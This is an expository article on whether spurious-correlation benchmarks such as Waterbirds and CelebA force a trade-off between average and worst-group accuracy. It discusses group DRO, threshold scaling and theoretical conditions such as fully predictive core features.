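# Whether spurious-correlation benchmarks force a trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy

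## The benchmarks, the two accuracies and what a trade-off means

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a label and some part of the input that holds for most training examples but has nothing to do with what the label means. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can classify most of the birds correctly from the background alone. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary image network on these photographs and measured an average accuracy of 97.3%. Its accuracy was 99.3% on landbirds over land and 96.3% on waterbirds over water, but only 73.3% on landbirds over water and 72.6% on waterbirds over land.

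That run is not unusually bad. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports the same 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. Some methods raise worst-group accuracy, but they often lower the average. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is avoidable, partly because they use "trade-off" for quite different claims.

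### Features, groups and accuracies

The core feature is the part of the input that defines the label, here the bird. The spurious feature, here the background, goes with the label in most training examples but does not define it. (The terminology varies a lot. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names under which people have studied the problem.)

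In some tasks the core feature is fully predictive, meaning that it determines the label without error. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes this as $y = d(s(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the core feature of the input $x$ and $d$ is a fixed rule. A core feature is noisy if the label remains uncertain even when the feature is known perfectly. One cause is label noise, which is a mismatch between an example's true class and the label recorded in the dataset.

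Write $a$ for the value of the spurious feature. A group is then a pair $g = (y, a)$, meaning all examples that share one recorded label and one value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In the majority groups the spurious feature agrees with the label (landbirds over land, waterbirds over water), and in the minority groups it does not. For a classifier $f$, the accuracy on a group is

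$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f) = P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big),$$

and if $p_g$ is the group's share of the training distribution, the two accuracies in dispute are

$$\mathrm{Avg}(f) = \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \mathrm{Worst}(f) = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds over land, 1,057 waterbirds over water, 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). The four group accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured average 97.3% when weighted by each group's share of the training set, and the 56 waterbirds over land carry only about 1% of the weight.

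If only the mix of groups changes, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, because it is still a weighted mean of the same four group accuracies. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, also report the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which they call unbiased accuracy. For the network of Liu and colleagues, this would be about 85.4%.

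A small calculation with 1,000 photographs shows how far apart average and worst-group accuracy can be. For simplicity, the majority is a single group of 950 and the minority a single group of 50.

| Classifier | Majority correct (of 950) | Minority correct (of 50) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 945 | 5 | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| B | 900 | 45 | 94.5% | 90.0% |
| C | 945 | 45 | 99.0% | 90.0% |

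Classifier A misclassifies nine tenths of the minority but still has an average accuracy of 95%. B is eighty points more accurate on the minority, but ranking by average accuracy puts A above B because one point on the majority counts as much as nineteen points on the minority. C beats both. People disagree about whether a classifier like C exists and whether anyone can train it.

The numbers for A are plausible. A rule that uses only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly (95.0%) and get every minority image wrong. Sagawa and colleagues came close to this with a real network that they stopped training after one pass through the data, which had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy.

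### The four datasets

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets and two text datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds over land |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
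| CivilComments | toxic or not toxic | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mentioned (four-group version) |

Sagawa and colleagues created the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, they split each kind evenly between water and land, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. The groups therefore make up different shares of the test set than of the training set, and researchers usually reweight the average back to the training shares. The reweighting matters when comparing papers, because the network that scored 97.3% in the opening example would score about 85.9% without it.

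CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities with recorded attributes. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), about 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Women who are not blond count as a minority group because they go against the correlation between being a woman and being blond, even though they are the largest of the four groups, with 71,629 images. The standard network of Liu and colleagues did worst on blond men, with an accuracy of 47.2%. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

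MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences introduced a correlation between negation and contradiction. When the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", the pair is a contradiction 76% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. The smallest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. Liu and colleagues found 80.4% accuracy on entailments with negation, the rarest group, and 67.9% on neutral pairs with negation.

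CivilComments holds online comments that crowdworkers marked as toxic or not. Its usual form comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data. Evaluation uses 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black, White) and the two labels. The smallest group holds 0.37% of the data, according to *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023). A comment can mention several identities or none, so the groups overlap and their shares do not add up to one. The weighted-sum formula therefore does not apply, and the average is the fraction of all comments that the model classifies correctly. For training, researchers often use four groups that do not overlap, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. The dataset's size also varies somewhat between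 papers, and *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists 148,304 training comments under the same name.

### Two training objectives

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

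where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts one example. Every example counts equally, so a group's influence is proportional to its size.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average over examples by the worst average over groups. With $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, Sagawa and colleagues minimize

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

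They derive this from a more general aim, a low loss under the least favourable mix of the groups. The loss of a mix is a weighted mean of the group losses, so the least favourable mix puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the model with each group's contribution scaled by its weight. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model is later applied to.

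The objective measures loss on the training examples, so a low value does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy on new ones. A large network can fit all its training data, including the rare groups. Its average and worst-group training losses are then both near zero, so the same network is nearly optimal for both objectives. Sagawa and colleagues got good results from group DRO on new data mainly after they added regularization, meaning penalties or early stopping that keep a network from fitting all the training data.

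### Three claims under one word

The strongest claim of a trade-off covers every function from inputs to labels, with unlimited data and accuracy measured on the full population. The average-optimal classifier, also called the Bayes classifier, has the highest possible average accuracy because it gives each input its most probable label under the training distribution. On a plot of average accuracy against worst-group accuracy, where each classifier is a point, the frontier consists of the points at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. If one classifier reaches the highest possible value of both, the frontier is a single point and there is no trade-off. If none does, the trade-off is forced, and no training method, network architecture or amount of data can remove it, because it depends only on the distribution.

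A weaker claim is that the trade-off holds within a restricted family of models, such as linear classifiers on a given set of features, or versions of one trained network that differ only in their decision threshold. Seo and Han study the second kind. They multiply a trained network's score for each class by a chosen factor, predict the class with the highest result, and trace average and worst-group accuracy as the factors vary. With two classes, this amounts to moving the threshold. On CelebA, a threshold more favourable to "blond" classifies more blond men correctly but misclassifies more non-blond women. One point of accuracy on non-blond women is about 716 training images, so accuracy on blond men would have to rise 52 points to offset its loss, ignoring the other two groups. That network does have a trade-off, but a network with better features has a different curve. Sagawa and colleagues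 also use "trade-off" for a restricted family when they discuss strongly regularized networks. These networks cannot fit every training example, and ERM and group DRO differ in which examples they fail to fit.

A trade-off can also be a pattern among trained models, in which training methods that give higher worst-group accuracy tend to give lower average accuracy. Liu and colleagues use "tradeoff" in this way. Such a pattern can depend on the optimizer, the stopping time, the tuning and the number of rare examples. It can appear even when the two accuracies do not conflict on the training data. The unregularized ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but their worst-group accuracies on new examples were 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. The networks had learned the rare groups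 in a way that did not generalize to new members, a pattern that the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports.

Evidence for one of these claims only partly supports the others. A classifier with perfect accuracy on every group in the population would show that no trade-off is forced. If every method in a table loses some average accuracy, that does not show that a trade-off is forced, because all the models may be well below the frontier. If a new method raises both accuracies, the old model was not on the frontier, but a forced trade-off could still begin at higher accuracies.

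Three positions recur in the literature. Puli and colleagues hold that in tasks like Waterbirds and CelebA the core feature determines the label, so the classifier with the best average accuracy depends only on that feature and no trade-off is forced. Seo and Han found the trade-off in all the existing methods they compared and call it inherent. The third position is that the answer depends on how noisy the core feature is. In Waterbirds, for example, the background can add information about the label only when the bird does not fully determine the label.

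## The case that no trade-off is forced when the core feature determines the label

The position of Puli and colleagues rests on an argument short enough to give in full. Suppose that $y = d(s(x))$ holds, with the same rule $d$, for every example in every group, and let $f^*(x) = d(s(x))$ be the classifier that applies this rule. It makes no errors in any group, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f^*) = 1 \ \text{ for every } g, \qquad \mathrm{Avg}(f^*) = \sum_g p_g = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Worst}(f^*) = 1.$$

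No accuracy can exceed 1, so no other classifier does better on either measure, and the frontier is the single point $(1, 1)$. This holds for any group shares that add up to one, including those of the Waterbirds training set and its evenly split test set.

Conversely, if every group has a positive share of the population, a classifier with an average accuracy of exactly 1 cannot make errors in any group, however rare. Someone who cared only about average accuracy and could find the best classifier for the whole population would therefore also get the best worst-group accuracy.

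That classifier can put some weight on the background without losing accuracy, as long as the weight never changes a prediction. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two binary features, a core feature that always equals the label and a spurious feature that usually does. A linear classifier centred between the classes gets all four combinations right whenever its weight on the core feature is larger than the absolute value of its weight on the spurious one.

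### Where the premise comes from

Puli and colleagues call such an $s(x)$ a perfect stable feature, and they call tasks like recognizing hair colour in a photograph perception tasks. They consider a family of distributions that differ in how the spurious feature goes with the label. Because $s(x)$ determines the label in all of them,

$$p_{\mathrm{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\mathrm{train}}(y \mid s(x)) = p_{\mathrm{test}}(y \mid x),$$

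and the best predictor for the training distribution is also the best for every other member of the family. Changing the shares of the four Waterbirds groups is one way of moving within such a family.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, adopt the same premise. They define the "invariant" features as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all the distributions it might face. They then study only tasks where this classifier has zero error on every distribution, a constraint they call fully predictive invariant features. Earlier theoretical work had explained why models rely on backgrounds by using examples with a noisy core feature, where the background supplies information that the core feature lacks. Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to know why models still rely on backgrounds when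 that explanation doesn't apply, and they cite Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of this kind. Like Puli and colleagues, they assume that no trade-off is forced so that they can study training, and neither group presents this as a finding about the datasets.

Ahuja and colleagues instead call the core features fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the core features are known ($y \perp x \mid s(x)$), and partially informative otherwise. Full informativeness is a weaker condition than full predictiveness because it allows random errors in the labels. Their model of the fully informative case flips each label with probability $q$ below one half, independently of all the features. The core rule then errs at rate $q$, but the background cannot help predict which labels are wrong.

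The difference matters for worst-group accuracy, because the groups are defined by the recorded label. Suppose that 1% of the labels in a dataset like Waterbirds are flipped at random. Under the training mix, "landbird" remains the best prediction for a landbird over land. But the group of recorded waterbirds over land now contains some mislabelled landbirds, and worst-group accuracy gives this group as much importance as one that is sixty times larger. In general, giving each group a new positive weight $w(y, a)$ changes the label probabilities from $P(y \mid s)$ to

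$$P'(y \mid s, a) \;\propto\; w(y, a)\, P(y \mid s).$$

If $P(y \mid s)$ is 0 or 1, no choice of weights can change it. If it lies in between, the background can carry information about the label in the new mix even though it carried none in the old one. Full informativeness is therefore enough to make the average-optimal classifier depend only on the bird, but the proof above needs full predictiveness. (Ahuja and colleagues are not contradicting themselves here. The shifts they study keep the noise independent of the features, which reweighting by recorded label does not.)

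Whether real datasets satisfy either condition depends on how people label them. Ahuja and colleagues hold that most human-labelled datasets are fully informative, since a person who names a digit looks at its shape and ignores its colour. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) likewise assumes that a person who labels a cow picks out the cow and disregards the field. In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), one of two fictional graduate students adds that datasets often combine several people's annotations to make the label nearly deterministic.

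Waterbirds fits this case unusually well. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains that a bird is labelled a waterbird if its annotated species is a seabird or waterfowl, and a landbird otherwise, so the label is an exact function of the annotated species. The species annotations also predate the pasted backgrounds, so the backgrounds cannot have influenced the labels. In CelebA, gender could have influenced the hair-colour labels, because anyone judging hair colour in a photograph can usually see the person's gender too.

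The same literature contains exceptions. Ahuja and colleagues point out that annotators may rely on the background when the object is blurred, which makes the core feature only partially informative. Puli and colleagues concede that some CivilComments labels are ambiguous, so that dataset may have no perfect stable feature. In the dialogue, one student mentions X-ray images labelled with biopsy results, which the images may not contain enough information to determine. The general claim about human annotation is plausible, but it is mostly an assumption. Ahuja and colleagues state this assumption when they place two further image datasets in the fully informative class, "assuming" that the annotators did not need the background.

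### What the proof needs

The rule linking the core feature to the label has to hold in every group. If the core feature is noisy, using the background can improve predictions in the majority groups and worsen them in the minority groups. Nagarajan and colleagues illustrate this with a core feature and a spurious feature that are both normally distributed around the label. The classifier with the best average accuracy adds the two features, weighting each according to how noisy it is. It approaches relying on the core feature alone only as that feature's noise shrinks to zero.

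*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) completes the comparison by analyzing linear classifiers in a similar Gaussian model. The spurious feature points towards the right label in the majority group and away from it in the minority group. If the core feature's mean is $\mu_c$ standard deviations from the decision boundary, the lowest possible worst-group error is $\Phi(-\mu_c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier attains this error only by giving the spurious feature no weight. But increasing that weight very slightly from zero lowers the majority's error by as much as it raises the minority's. Average error therefore falls whenever the majority makes up more than half of the data, so the classifier with the lowest average error does not have the lowest worst-group error.

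A labelling rule that differs between groups is less of a problem. Suppose annotators call a certain hair colour "blond" on women and "brown" on men. Hair colour, the core feature, no longer determines the label by itself, but hair colour and gender together do. A classifier that uses both can therefore classify every example correctly, and the frontier is still the point $(1, 1)$. So the proof needs only that the input as a whole determines the label. If the core feature alone determines it, then a perfect classifier also need not use the spurious feature.

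The model family also has to contain the rule that maps the core feature to the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a regression example in which $y = x^2$, so the input determines the output exactly. But the only linear predictor that works equally well under every spread of $x$ always predicts zero.

A similar problem can produce a trade-off in classification. In one example, the core feature is −1, 0 or 1, and the label is "waterbird" at −1 and 1 and "landbird" at 0. Half of the birds are waterbirds, split equally between −1 and 1, and 95% of the birds at each value are on the background that matches their label. A linear classifier that uses the core feature and the background cannot classify every bird correctly, because on either background the landbirds lie between the waterbirds at −1 and those at 1.

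| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, best average | 96.25% | 0% |
| Linear, best worst group | 75% | 50% |
| Linear with the square of the core feature added | 100% | 100% |

The linear classifier with the highest average accuracy misclassifies every landbird over water. Among linear classifiers, the trade-off lowers average accuracy by more than twenty points even though the core feature is fully predictive, and adding one input removes the trade-off. Nagarajan and colleagues avoid this complication by choosing their target classifier from the model family, so a target with zero error always belongs to that family.

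Finally, the evaluation has to use the labels that the rule determines. If an annotator recorded the wrong species for a landbird, so that it was labeled as a waterbird, a classifier that recognizes the bird correctly is marked wrong. The proof requires the core feature to predict the recorded label, and a feature may not do so even if it determines the true class perfectly.

The amount of training data is not among these conditions, because the proof concerns the whole population. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) makes the same separation for a closely related problem, in which one model serves several demographic groups. It distinguishes describing the frontier, which requires full knowledge of the data distribution, from how closely a designer can approach it with a limited sample. In a coloured-digit experiment from *Is Spurious Correlation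 Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM was less accurate under a changed colour correlation than a reference model given the digits in grey. The gap was 13 points when both had 500 training examples and 3 points when both had 2,000.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) attributes a trained model's reliance on a spurious correlation, when the labelling process is the same everywhere, to one of three causes: the test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs, there were too few examples, or the model had too little capacity. Puli and colleagues and Nagarajan and colleagues add explanations based on how gradient descent chooses among classifiers that fit the training data. None of these explanations affects whether a perfect classifier exists.

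### How exact the core feature has to be

Few datasets are likely to have a core feature that determines the label in every example. How much of the argument holds without that premise depends on which conclusion is meant.

The strongest version of the no-trade-off claim is that one classifier is optimal on every group separately. Each group contains only examples with one recorded label, so always predicting that label, such as "waterbird" for waterbirds over land, is always right on that group. The highest possible accuracy on each group taken alone is therefore 1, however noisy the data. A single classifier can match that on all groups at once only if it makes no errors, which means that the input must determine the label. If the core feature carries all the information that the input has about the label, this version holds if and only if the core feature determines the label.

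The dispute about trade-offs concerns a more modest claim, namely that average and worst-group accuracy reach their maximum in the same classifier. This can be true with a noisy core feature. It is enough that the average-optimal classifier $f$ happens to be equally accurate in all groups, because then, for any rival $r$,

$$\mathrm{Worst}(r) \le \mathrm{Avg}(r) \le \mathrm{Avg}(f) = \mathrm{Worst}(f).$$

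For example, suppose the two labels are equally common, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a two-valued core feature, the bird, agrees with the label 97% of the time in every group. The bird is right and the background wrong in $0.97 \times 0.05 = 0.0485$ of cases, while the reverse is true in $0.03 \times 0.95 = 0.0285$. The best policy is therefore to follow the bird every time, which gives 97% accuracy on average and in each group. There is no trade-off, even though the core feature is noisy and the spurious correlation is strong.

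If the core feature is right only 90% of the time, following the background gives a higher average accuracy (95%) but a worst-group accuracy of zero, so a trade-off appears. A trade-off arises more easily in the Gaussian case than in the two-valued one because some birds always fall so close to the decision boundary that even weak evidence from the background changes the best guess.

A third possibility is that the core feature is almost perfect and the two maxima do come apart. The possible gains are then small. Suppose the core classifier $f^*$ errs at rate $e_g$ in group $g$. Any rival $r$ has an accuracy of at most 1 in that group, so it improves on $f^*$ there by at most $e_g$. Averaging over the groups gives

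$$\mathrm{Avg}(r) - \mathrm{Avg}(f^*) \;\le\; \sum_g p_g\, e_g.$$

The worst-group accuracy of $f^*$ is $1 - \max_g e_g$, and that of the rival is at most 1, so

$$\mathrm{Worst}(r) - \mathrm{Worst}(f^*) \;\le\; \max_g e_g.$$

If the core classifier misclassifies 1% of the examples in the majority groups of Waterbirds and 5% of those in the minority groups, its average accuracy is 98.8% and its worst-group accuracy is 95%. No other classifier can improve average accuracy by more than 1.2 points or worst-group accuracy by more than 5 points.

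*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* proves a related bound for shifts between environments, such as the different places where photographs were taken. If the probability of each label given the features changes by at most $\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$ between environments, and the training loss is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}}$ at every value of the features, then the loss in any environment is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$, where $C$ is the largest possible loss on one example. The training loss must be low at every feature value, not just on average, because a test distribution might contain many more of the difficult cases. The bound for groups doesn't need this condition because it starts from the error rate in each group.

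Both inequalities limit how much better a rival can do than the core classifier, but they limit how much worse it can do far less tightly. Suppose the core classifier errs on 1% of every Waterbirds group, or about 48 of the 4,795 training images. A rival could make the same number of errors, but make them all on the 56 images of waterbirds over land. Its average accuracy would be the same, but its accuracy on that group would be about 14%. A small amount of noise could therefore still make the average-optimal classifier very bad for a rare group. However, the bound guarantees that choosing the core classifier instead would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

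If the bird predicts the recorded label with at most 2.7% error in every Waterbirds group, a classifier that uses only the bird is at least 97.3% accurate in every group, and therefore on average. Its average accuracy then at least matches the 97.3% of Liu and colleagues' ordinary network. Achieving a worst-group accuracy of, say, 90% would require a lower average than that only if the bird-only classifier erred on more than 2.7% of the population or more than 10% of some group.

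## The case that the trade-off is inherent

Seo and Han base their argument on trained classifiers rather than the theoretical perfect classifier that Puli and colleagues use. They ran many training methods repeatedly on CelebA and found that, across runs, average accuracy fell as worst-group accuracy rose. They then obtained the same pattern from a single trained ERM network by changing only how its scores were converted into predictions.

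The second result makes the first seem much less likely to be an accident of particular methods. If elaborate training procedures only reach points on a curve that one ordinary network already provides, the curve may well be a property of the task.

### Moving along the curve without retraining

Seo and Han call their method class-specific scaling. If $p_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $s_c$ is the positive factor chosen for that class, the prediction is

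$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \; s_c\, p_c(x).$$

With two classes whose scores add up to one, the network predicts "blond" when

$$p_{\text{blond}}(x) > \frac{s_{\text{not}}}{s_{\text{not}} + s_{\text{blond}}}.$$

Equal factors give the usual threshold of 0.5. If the factor for "blond" is four times the factor for "not blond", the threshold drops to 0.2, and the label of a photograph with a blond score of 0.3 changes from "not blond" to "blond".

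To choose the factors, one computes the scores on a validation set with group labels, tries many combinations, and records the average and worst-group accuracy for each. One then applies the combination that best serves the chosen aim to new photographs. The search takes almost no computation because the network stays the same.

On CelebA, the unscaled ERM network of Seo and Han had a worst-group accuracy of 34.5% and an average accuracy of 95.5%. Scaling raised worst-group accuracy to 82.8%. That number is easy to misread, because the comparison it comes from maximizes each accuracy separately, and no single choice of factors gives all the best values. Seo and Han also report pairs of accuracies that the scaled network reaches together:

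| Scaling factors | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 34.5% |
| Chosen for average accuracy | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Chosen for worst-group accuracy | 92.2% | 82.1% |

Between the last two rows, worst-group accuracy rises by 37.1 points and average accuracy falls by 3.6. In a dataset with the size and mix of CelebA's training set, that would mean about 5,900 more errors overall but about 500 more blond men classified correctly, assuming blond men are the worst group in both rows. The unscaled network has lower average and worst-group accuracy than the second row, so the default threshold was not on the network's frontier.

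These numbers show that reporting worst-group accuracy alone can make a new method look like a large advance over ERM when a different threshold would have done as much. *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, an earlier version of the same work, reports that existing methods gain mainly by sacrificing average accuracy, and that a scaled ERM network matches or even outperforms recent methods.

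Seo and Han therefore propose to compare whole curves. Their measure, robust coverage, is the area under the frontier that scaling traces. For each required level $c$ of average accuracy, one takes the highest worst-group accuracy among the factors that meet the requirement, and then adds up over all levels:

$$\text{Coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_{s}\,\big\{\mathrm{Worst}(s) : \mathrm{Avg}(s) \ge c\big\}\, dc.$$

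A perfect classifier has a coverage of 1. The unscaled CelebA network, as a single point, covers $0.955 \times 0.345 \approx 0.33$. The two scaled points alone cover about 0.77, because the one with 82.1% worst-group accuracy meets every average-accuracy requirement up to 92.2%, and the other meets those from there to 95.8%. The measure is designed so that a method that only moves along the same curve leaves the area unchanged.

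Coverage is oddly weighted, though. Nearly all of the area it measures lies at average accuracies below 92%, where few people would want to operate, so it depends mostly on the highest worst-group accuracy that scaling can reach. Two networks could have very different worst-group accuracies at average accuracies between 92% and 96% and still have almost the same coverage.

### Which metrics conflict in the largest comparison

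Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They call the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important metrics "fundamental". Those metrics are mainly worst-case precision and calibration error, so the finding gives Seo and Han less support than it may seem to.

The precision of a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest value across the classes. A model that predicts "blond" more readily tends to label more blond men correctly, which raises accuracy on that group, but it also tends to mislabel more people who aren't blond, which lowers precision. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 62.6% with ERM and 89.0% with group DRO, but worst-case precision fell from 76.4% to 61.5%, meaning that nearly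 four in ten of the group DRO models' "blond" predictions were wrong.

Calibration error, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies, rose from 3.3% to 8.0% in the same comparison. This is expected when a method gives rare groups extra weight in training, because the model then assigns probabilities as if blond men were more common than they are.

For accuracy itself, however, the main correlation is positive. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rises with adjusted accuracy, which Seo and Han call unbiased accuracy. This is unsurprising, because a rare group affects this unweighted mean as much as a common one does. In a note on possible harms, Yang and colleagues do say that robustness lowers overall accuracy on the training distribution, but this is a remark about practice, separate from the correlations they call fundamental.

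"Inherent" is too strong even for a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision. In their Waterbirds results, retraining only the last layer of the network improved both metrics over ERM, raising worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. The evenly split test set may make precision easier to keep. But a classifier without errors would score perfectly on both metrics, so their definitions don't force a trade-off.

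In another experiment from the same work, more relevant to the dispute about average accuracy, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training without group labels. They measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the best stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 18.6 points on CelebA and 30.9 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, but only 1.9 on MetaShift, which uses photographs of cats and dogs. The mean loss over six datasets was 15.0 points. Stopping when the class with the lowest accuracy did best, which requires only ordinary class labels, lost 1.8 points.

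So the version of a network with the best average accuracy is often a bad choice for the worst group. The experiment does not report how much lower average accuracy is at the other stopping points, so it provides less evidence about the size of the trade-off. The large variation between datasets also fits poorly with a trade-off inherent in the two measures themselves.

### Other reports, and the use of context

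The pattern also appears in newer kinds of models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes an experiment with two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), which answer questions about images. The fine-tuning data mixed ordinary examples with examples that contain a spurious correlation, and the share of spurious examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The test used types of spurious correlation that were absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share increased, both models became more accurate on the spurious examples and less accurate on the ordinary ones.

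Every added spurious example replaced an ordinary one, so some of the loss on ordinary examples may reflect having fewer of them to train on. Adding spurious examples while keeping the number of ordinary ones fixed would separate this effect from that of the spurious examples themselves. In Kumar's Waterbirds experiment, rebalancing the training data produced a similar trade-off on a small scale. It raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on the majority groups by one to two points, though in a single training run.

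In their survey of the field, Ye and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group and average performance "irreconcilable" in practice. They base this on existing methods, many of which improve one but worsen the other. They conclude that the trade-off makes it hard to choose which model to deploy, and they ask whether worst-group accuracy is a good objective at all.

They also suggest that removing spurious features might be a mistake, because these features often come from an object's surroundings, which can be informative. Cows are commonly found on grass, so a distant brown shape in a photograph is more likely to be a cow if it is in a field than if it is on a beach. A model that ignores the field loses this information.

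This is the best argument for expecting a trade-off in the data as well as in the models. It holds only if the animal is hard to recognize from its own appearance and the photographs the model is used on have roughly the same mix of animals and backgrounds as the training set. A farmer sorting photographs from one pasture can probably count on that mix. For someone looking for cows that have strayed onto a beach, average accuracy on the training distribution measures the wrong thing, and relying on the background is harmful.

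### One network's curve and the frontier of all classifiers

The main reply to Seo and Han is that scaling traces the curve of only one scoring function, and the frontier of all classifiers lies on or above every network's curve.

A small example shows how much depends on the scores. Suppose that 95% of the photographs show non-blond women and 5% show blond men, leaving out the other two groups. A network gives each photograph a score for blondness. The women's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the men's a normal distribution with mean $d$, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold $t$, the accuracies on the two groups are

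$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{women}} = \Phi(t), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{men}} = \Phi(d - t),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Raising $t$ helps the women and hurts the men. Worst-group accuracy is highest at the midpoint, $t = d/2$. Average accuracy is highest at $t = d/2 + \ln(19)/d$, because the women are 19 times as numerous.

| Distance $d$ between the means | Threshold with best average (average / worst group) | Threshold with best worst group (average / worst group) |
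|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% / 31.8% | 84.1% / 84.1% |
| 4 | 99.2% / 89.7% | 97.7% / 97.7% |
| 6 | 99.9% / 99.4% | 99.9% / 99.9% |

When the scores overlap heavily, the choice of threshold matters a great deal, and the first row looks rather like CelebA. At a distance of 6, the choice hardly matters. If every blond man scored higher than every non-blond woman, a threshold in the gap would classify everyone correctly and the frontier would shrink to a single point. All three rows have the same group sizes and differ only in the quality of the scores.

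Whether the trade-off is inherent depends on why the scores overlap. Some of the photographs may be too ambiguous to show whether the person counts as blond, in which case every network's scores will overlap. Or the photographs may contain enough information to decide, and this network has failed to extract it. Both cases produce the same curve, so the curve cannot be used to distinguish them.

Many training methods fall on similar curves, which is somewhat better evidence, since different networks could fail in different ways. But methods compared on CelebA learn from the same photographs, including the same 1,387 blond men, and usually start from the same kind of pretrained network, so they may well fail in the same ways. Small samples can distort the shape of a curve as well as its height. Fallah and colleagues find that limited data affects demographic groups unequally.

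Seo and Han themselves provide evidence that the curve from a single set of factors is not the frontier. Their second version of scaling lets the factors vary between inputs. It clusters examples by the similarity of their internal features in the network, then searches for a separate set of factors for each cluster. A new photograph gets the factors of the cluster it falls into. This version can improve both average and worst-group accuracy without changing the network.

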